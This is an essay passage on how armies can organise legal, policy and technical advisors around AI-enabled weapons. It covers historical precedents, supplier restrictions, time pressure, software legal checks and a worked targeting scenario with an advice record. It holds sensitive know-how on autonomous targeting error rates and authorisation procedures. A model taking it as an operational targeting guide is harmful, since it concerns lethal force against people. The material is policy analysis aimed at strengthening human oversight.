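
After reading the one-page briefing on the forest, the brigade commander still has to hear from the legal advisor and, in some forces, a policy advisor. Headquarters have worked with lawyers, diplomats and scientists for decades, so an army that adds a technical advisor can adapt existing arrangements. These arrangements differ in who appoints the advisor, whom the advisor can call for support, and what happens when the commander disagrees with the advice.

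### Lawyers

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to commanders "at the appropriate level". Each state chooses that level, and advisers may be soldiers or civilians. *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* (Dinstein, 2021) says that armies used to post lawyers mainly to division headquarters, but increasingly post them to brigades and even to smaller formations acting independently. The United States accepts Article 82, although it objects to many other parts of the Protocol. According to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, the duty is also customary law and applies in civil wars.

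Dinstein thinks lawyers must be able to warn a commander without waiting for a question. To do this, they need access, enough rank and some distance from the ordinary chain of command. The ICRC describes two models. In one, the lawyer answers only to the local commander. In the other, the defence ministry's legal department also gives overall direction, so the lawyer has someone to call if the commander reacts badly.

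Most American services assign judge advocates on the recommendation of the service's top lawyer, under *10 USC 806* (OpenJurist). The same statute, written mainly for courts-martial, lets a command's lawyer contact the lawyers of higher commands directly. Another statute, *10 U.S.C. § 7037* (FindLaw), forbids anyone in the Department of Defense from interfering with the independent advice that Army lawyers give commanders.

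Commanders can usually overrule their lawyers. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) quotes the maxim "JAGs advise; commanders decide", and adds that it applies to choices between lawful options. The paper also separates law, which commanders must follow, from "legal policy", which is advice about what would be prudent. In Israel, however, military lawyers can in practice veto a commander's decision, according to Dinstein.

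### Policy advisors

The UK government's *Deployers Guide Working With Civilian Advisers* states that policy and legal advisors are permanent members of a deployed British headquarters but take direction from the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs operations overseas. A senior official in the defence ministry is responsible for choosing and deploying policy advisors, according to a ministry job advertisement. A vacancy notice for NATO's Maritime Command describes a similar post, whose holder evaluates planned operations and advises the commander on their political consequences.

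American policy advisors mostly come from the State Department. According to CEPA's *A Corps of Battlefield Diplomats for the Next Hot War*, their value lies in their regional knowledge and their contacts in Washington, embassies and foreign institutions. During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, some worked at division headquarters or lower. Other countries began using policy advisors more recently. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence first deployed an official under its own scheme in August 2021, according to its *Policy Advisor programme*. A brigade may well have no policy advisor and have to call its division for advice.

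A commander may reject a policy advisor's prediction that a strike will anger the provincial governor. But if the advisor is passing on a government order not to strike, the commander has to obey it or get it changed. A prediction and an order can sound the same over a bad radio link, so the commander should ask which one the advisor is giving.

### Scientists at headquarters

The closest precedent for a technical advisor is the operations analyst of the Second World War, whose work the British called operational research. The physicist Patrick Blackett joined the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command in March 1941 and that autumn wrote an influential memorandum, "Scientists at the Operational Level", according to INFORMS's *Patrick M. S. Blackett*. Blackett wanted scientists in or near the operations room because the signals, track charts and combat reports were there, and secrecy kept most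 of this material from distant laboratories.

Blackett's colleague E. J. Williams showed what such a scientist could contribute. Aircrews had depth charges that worked as their makers intended, but set them to explode about 100 feet down because they assumed a submarine would see the aircraft and dive. Once a submarine had dived that far, the crew could no longer see it and had to guess where it was. The submarines they could aim at were still near the surface, where a charge exploding at 100 feet did little harm. Williams recommended a setting of about 25 feet, and attacks became much more successful.

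Nobody had asked Williams's question before, which seems to have been typical. A book review from the Naval Submarine League quotes Blackett's observation that research groups mostly found the vital problems themselves instead of getting them from the staff. An air marshal quoted in the same review thought scientists should "stick to their lasts". If technical advisors are only allowed to answer questions, problems like the logging trucks might never come up.

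The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) reports that the head of an operational research section usually ranked below the staff officers he advised, but had direct access to the commander-in-chief. The scientists rarely if ever did more than advise. When Fighter Command moved its section away from headquarters for a while in 1943, the work soon fell below standard. At a meeting with no scientist present, Coastal Command once decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace its depth charge. The official history calls this almost certainly a mistake.

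*Working with Montgomery* (Schonland, 2006), written in 1951, describes Basil Schonland's time as scientific adviser at Field Marshal Montgomery's headquarters. He took the post two months before the Normandy landings, which he thought was too late to help much with the plans. He asked for a staff of only one officer, a clerk and a driver, and brought specialists over from England when he needed them. He was a brigadier, and believed that a lower rank would have made the work almost impossible. His main task was to get busy officers to act on the research section's reports, since some of its ideas stayed "buried in reports that were never read".

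| Advisor | Who appoints them | Whom they can contact outside the command | Can the commander overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American military lawyer | The armed service, usually on its top lawyer's recommendation | Lawyers at higher headquarters | Yes, between lawful options |
| British policy advisor | The Permanent Joint Headquarters | The same headquarters, which directs them | Yes on predictions, no on government orders |
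| Wartime scientist | The ministries recruited them for the commands | Laboratories and other scientists, mainly on technical matters | Yes |

Schonland needed the commander's approval to send reports about operations to the War Office, which might take a long time, but he could pass on purely technical information without it. A technical advisor for an AI-enabled weapon should not copy this arrangement in full. The advisor should be free to tell the programme office and other units at once that version 4.2 marks logging trucks, even if the commander would rather not disclose the attack that revealed it. Advice on the commander's own plans can stay inside the headquarters.

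### What the advisors need from one another

A legal advisor who hears only that the munition is "reliable" can't tell whether the brigade has done everything feasible to verify its targets. If the technical advisor adds that the munition marked 3 of 20 logging trucks as launchers, the legal advisor can ask for a second look at every vehicle it marks on the timber roads.

The technical advisor can't settle the matter alone either, because test data don't show how many false marks are acceptable in order to find one more launcher. The lawyer can identify the trade-offs that the law forbids, and the commander chooses among the rest.

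Policy may then rule out some of the remaining options. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses, including some that the law would have allowed, because civilian deaths were turning Afghans against the foreign troops. A policy advisor also needs the technical figures before promising anything to a governor, because a munition that marked none of 40 cars, buses and tractors as targets in a trial might still mark one in use.

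### When the supplier sets limits

Suppliers sometimes restrict how customers may use their models. A restriction such as "not tested over snow" is evidence about performance, and the technical advisor can weigh it against other evidence. A restriction such as "not for autonomous weapons" may instead reflect what the company is willing to take part in, even if the model would work well.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about limits of this kind. The Next Web reported in "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026) that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Anthropic's federal contract ended on 27 February 2026. The Pentagon also designated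 the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld that designation two to one in September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026) that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation.

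A field commander can't resolve such a dispute but may have to plan around it. The technical advisor should know which companies' models are inside the software and what would stop working without them. The legal advisor can find out whether a contract limits the planned use, and the policy advisor may hear early that the government is about to drop a supplier. If nobody puts these facts together, a headquarters could lose part of its targeting software during an operation with no substitute ready.

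### Five ways to organise the advice

The staffing figures below are for a hypothetical army with 30 brigades in ten divisions, all using AI-enabled weapons. The figures are invented, but they show roughly how the costs compare.

| Arrangement | Speed | Independence | Cost | Who answers for the technical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate technical advisor in each brigade | Fast | Good if someone outside the brigade appoints and assesses them | 60 posts, for day and night shifts | The advisor |
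| Lawyers with technical training | Fast | Strong legal protection, but no second expert | No new posts, 30 working years of training | The lawyer, along with the legal advice |
| A joint cell of all three advisors in each division | Slower for brigades | Good if each advisor can dissent | 20 technical posts | The cell's technical member, if it records opinions separately |
| Remote experts | Fast for familiar questions, none if the link fails | Good | 12 posts | The expert on duty, if someone logs the call |
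| Engineers in the targeting room | Very fast | Weak if they built the system or must produce targets | A few engineers for each room | Easily blurred |

A separate advisor can walk over to the air planners and ask how high the munition will fly. That is hard to do from another city, as Fighter Command's scientists found. But separate advisors are expensive, and an army would probably fill some of the 60 posts with people who aren't good enough. The advisor also has nothing like the statutory protection that the American lawyer has. A defence ministry could provide some protection by forbidding commanders to punish advisors for their technical advice, and by having a senior technical officer outside the brigade write the advisor's annual performance report.

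Giving military lawyers technical training would avoid creating a new post, and lawyers already advise commanders. But sending two from each brigade on a six-month course would take up 30 years of legal working time, and military lawyers already prosecute crimes, draft wills and review contracts. Governments can also assign them to other work. The United States has about 5,000 military lawyers on active duty, and roughly 600 served as immigration judges and special prosecutors, according to Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*. Some lawyers would be excellent at reading test reports. But if the same person estimates the error rate and then judges whether the attack is lawful, a mistake in the estimate will probably pass unchecked into the legal advice.

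In a joint cell, the legal, policy and technical advisors would hear each other's assumptions before advising the commander. But a small team that meets every day may start to settle its differences privately and send the commander a single recommendation that doesn't mention them. Each advisor should therefore write a separate opinion, even if it's only two lines long.

Remote support needs fewer experts because many units share them. If each of the 30 brigades asks two questions a day and each answer takes half an hour, that is 30 hours of work a day. Four desks staffed in three shifts, a total of 12 people, could handle this and busy periods. A software update may prompt all 30 brigades to call on the same morning, but one answer would often serve them all. Dinstein points out that legal advice already reaches lower units by email with hardly any delay. However, the experts can't see the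 brigade's map, and an enemy who jams the link cuts off the advice just when the munitions start to behave unexpectedly.

The Israeli military reportedly has legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise proposed targets together in a "Target Room". An engineer there could recognise a familiar kind of mistaken target within seconds. But engineers who helped to build the software would be checking their own work, under pressure from officers who want targets. Accounts of Lavender, in which an officer spent 20 seconds on each name, also suggest that many targets may receive no such review. The public record doesn't make clear how many targets pass through the room or how often an engineer has stopped one.

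A mixture of these arrangements would probably work best. Each division would have a technical advisor who meets the legal and policy advisors, visits the brigades before they use a new weapon, and can call a remote team with questions about the model. Brigades that use autonomous weapons heavily would get their own advisor. This would cost far less than 60 posts and still put someone close to the planning. No experiment has compared these arrangements, so an army should try two or three of them in exercises with faults planted in the software, and count how many faults the advisors catch under each.

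### No time at the map board

In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, recalled that a lawyer had always stood beside him when he made strike decisions in Iraq and Afghanistan, but warned that in a future war "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard". In Army experiments the previous autumn, AI had helped cut the time between detecting a target and alerting the artillery from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reports that neither Murray nor the speakers who followed him had a solution to this lack of time.

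The complaint is older than AI. An Israeli commission on the 2006 war with Hezbollah concluded that commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting instead of consulting lawyers. Dinstein replies that lawyers sit in large headquarters, where officers hold discussions all the time, and that commanders often ask for the advice themselves. This answers the commission fairly well, but Murray was also describing a headquarters, where the discussion itself has become too slow.

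An article in The Cove gives a fictional example. At 02:47, a partner country's model recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 of them. The article proposes five questions for the legal officer, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, where the data came from, and what the officer would ask with ten more seconds. These are good questions, but the officer has only six seconds for each. Nobody can establish the origin of a model's training data in that time, so most of the answers have to be prepared before the model recommends a target.

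Much of the advice can therefore move to the authorisation stage, when the commander decides whether and how to use the weapon. A lawyer who gets 30 seconds for each of 60 proposed strikes has half an hour in total. The three advisors could instead spend a day beforehand deciding which kinds of target, roads, hours and thresholds are acceptable, and what evidence an operator needs for each. Before each strike, the operator would then only have to check whether it meets those conditions. In the slides *Law Formation and Development*, Meier, the US Army's special assistant for law of war matters, also accepts that lawyers won't always be present, and wants them to train commanders before a war to judge legal risk by themselves.

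For autonomous weapons, this is the only possible time to give advice, because there may be no separate decision to strike. Murray thought automatic fire at drones and missiles that meet preset criteria might be necessary, but wanted a human involved in any decision to use lethal force against people.

Advice given in advance can go out of date, so an approval should have an expiry time and a list of events that end it early, such as a software update. It should also include a rule for cases it doesn't cover. The safest rule is that the operator doesn't attack unless someone with authority has time to examine the case properly. Some real targets will escape as a result. If a headquarters is losing many of them, it can ask the advisors to extend the rules, which is better than letting each operator loosen them during an operation.

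### Shared blame and advice as cover

When there are three advisors, each may assume that another has dealt with a difficult question. In principle the commander remains responsible for everything. In CNAS's *Judge Advocates General* (2025), Admiral John Richardson, a former head of the US Navy, recalls wanting detailed legal advice so that he could choose where to take risks. But commanders can't make that choice if they don't know that a question has gone unanswered. Each question therefore needs one named person who is responsible for answering it. For example, the technical advisor could be responsible for error rates and the intelligence chief for the age of the records, so that neither can later claim that Maven was supposed to check them.

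Israel's lawyers have a veto that can stop an unlawful strike, but it also makes them partly decision-makers. A technical advisor with a veto would share in the decision too, without a lawyer's training in judging harm to civilians. It seems better to let the technical advisor delay an attack briefly for stated reasons, such as an unapproved software version, and to leave the final decision with the commander.

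A commander might also seek advice mainly for self-protection. Dinstein argues that a court can't convict a commander of a war crime for relying in good faith on legal advice that wasn't manifestly wrong, because the crime requires intent. The lawyer who wrongly dismissed doubts about the target may face charges as an accomplice. Ignoring correct advice would count against the commander at sentencing. Baker and colleagues write that American commanders remain accountable whatever advice they receive. This is compatible with Dinstein's argument, because a commander can lose a post without having committed a crime.

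The protection that advice gives commanders is also a reason for them to keep asking until someone says yes. If the technical advisor objects to a flight over the roads, the supplier's engineer may be willing to call the munition safe. A headquarters can make this harder by recording everyone the commander asked and what they answered. Figures in the advice also help, because a commander who was told in writing that three marks in four would be trucks can't later claim not to have known. A commander who was told only "cleared by technical staff" could easily make that claim.

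### Could software give the legal advice?

In *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers*, written in about 2019, Coppersmith, a US Air Force reserve lawyer, argues that if weapons decide at machine speed, only a machine can advise them in time. He proposes training a legal AI on records of air operations, such as the more than 20,000 combat sorties a year that American and allied aircraft had flown over Iraq and Syria. The records included the rules of engagement and the outcomes. The AI could serve every unit at once, apply a change in the rules across a whole theatre immediately, and refer conflicts between rules to a person.

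The main risk, which Coppersmith also identifies, is that even the programmers of such a system may not understand how it reached its answer, so users can't easily tell a clever solution from a mistake. Language models now handle legal texts far better than the programs Coppersmith had in mind, but that doesn't remove this problem.

Some legal checks suit software well. A program can compare a target's position with a list of hospitals, confirm that the approval hasn't expired, and check that the rules of engagement allow attacks on launchers. These checks have definite answers, and testers can run the program on thousands of invented cases to measure how often it is right.

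Deciding whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive requires someone to weigh lives against a military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Training a model on past strikes wouldn't provide one, because the records show what commanders did, and few courts have ruled on whether they were right. A model trained on a careless campaign would learn to treat careless strikes as normal.

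The program would also depend on the targeting software for its facts. If a detector mislabels a logging truck as a launcher, even a legal AI that applies the law perfectly will treat the truck as a lawful target. A human lawyer can make the same mistake, but one who knows that there are logging trucks in the area may ask to see the image. For now, legal software is probably best used to block attacks that break a definite rule, leaving approval to people. Officers should not treat an attack as legally cleared just because the software did not block it.

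### One disagreement, from question to record

Advisors will sometimes still disagree after this preparation, and the commander needs a way to decide while keeping track of who gave what advice. Suppose rockets fired from the forest kill four people in a town on the evening of 12 November. The intelligence staff expect a launcher to use the eastern road between 7 and 9 the next morning. The operations officer asks the commander to lift the ban on searching within 500 metres of that road for those two hours.

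The technical advisor objects that about 12 logging trucks will pass in that time, and at the 15 per cent rate from the trial the munition will wrongly mark about two of them. It finds 70 per cent of launchers at the forest edge, so only about one mark in four is likely to be the launcher. An operator has to approve each attack, but in the trial the operators recognised only two of the three wrongly marked trucks. They would have approved an attack on the third, which is one truck in 20, or 5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of attacking at least one of the 12 trucks is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 per cent. The advisor adds that this estimate is based on a single truck in the trial and could be far too high or too low.

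The legal advisor had been inclined to agree to the flight, because the launcher is a lawful target and is killing civilians. But the brigade has a spare drone with a heat camera that could look at any marked vehicle from the side within three minutes. Given the 46 per cent figure, the legal advisor now says that attacking without that check would not be taking every feasible precaution. The operations officer objects that the launcher may escape in that time. The legal advisor accepts this but still thinks the check is feasible.

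The policy advisor joins by radio from the division. The government has promised the provincial governor not to attack anything on the eastern road while it is open to civilians, so policy forbids an attack that the law would allow. The brigade commander can't overrule that promise, but the governor agrees to close the road from 8 to 9.

Because of the closure, the advisor now expects only about two trucks, whose drivers haven't heard the news, and lowers the estimated chance of attacking one to about 10 per cent, before counting the drone check. The advisor still recommends waiting a day, because nobody has tested whether the drone crew can tell a covered launcher from a load of logs. The commander decides to go ahead, and an officer writes down the decision.

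| Entry | 12 November, 22:40 |
|---|---|
| Question | May the munition search the eastern road tomorrow from 8 to 9? |
| Technical advice | No. There is about a 10% chance of attacking a truck before the drone check, and the check is untested. Would agree if the drone crew first identified 20 vehicles correctly. |
| Legal advice | Lawful if the drone crew confirms each target. |
| Policy advice | Permitted only while the road is closed. |
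| Decision | Approved on both conditions, with one attack at most. |
| Reason for overruling | Rockets killed four people tonight, and a day's delay could allow another attack. |
| Approval ends | At 9, or earlier if the road reopens, snow settles or the software changes. |

Filling in this table takes perhaps five minutes. Each advisor confirms their own line, so that nobody softens an objection into "some concerns". The technical advisor has to state what evidence would remove the objection, which makes it harder to refuse everything just to be safe. If the decision had been too urgent to fill in the table first, the staff could have recorded the conversation and done it afterwards. The Cove's article suggests also recording the model's name, its confidence score and any doubts about its training data after each AI-derived strike.

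Some commanders may avoid asking for advice if they know that a dissent could appear in an investigation. The form should therefore have a line for every advisor, including a reason if the advisor wasn't consulted. Not consulting an advisor would then be at least as awkward to explain as an objection.

At 8:40 the next morning, the munition marks a vehicle on the closed road. The drone crew can see something long under a tarpaulin, but trees hide the rest. There is no time to assemble the advisors, and no need to. The crew hasn't confirmed the target, so the operator doesn't attack.
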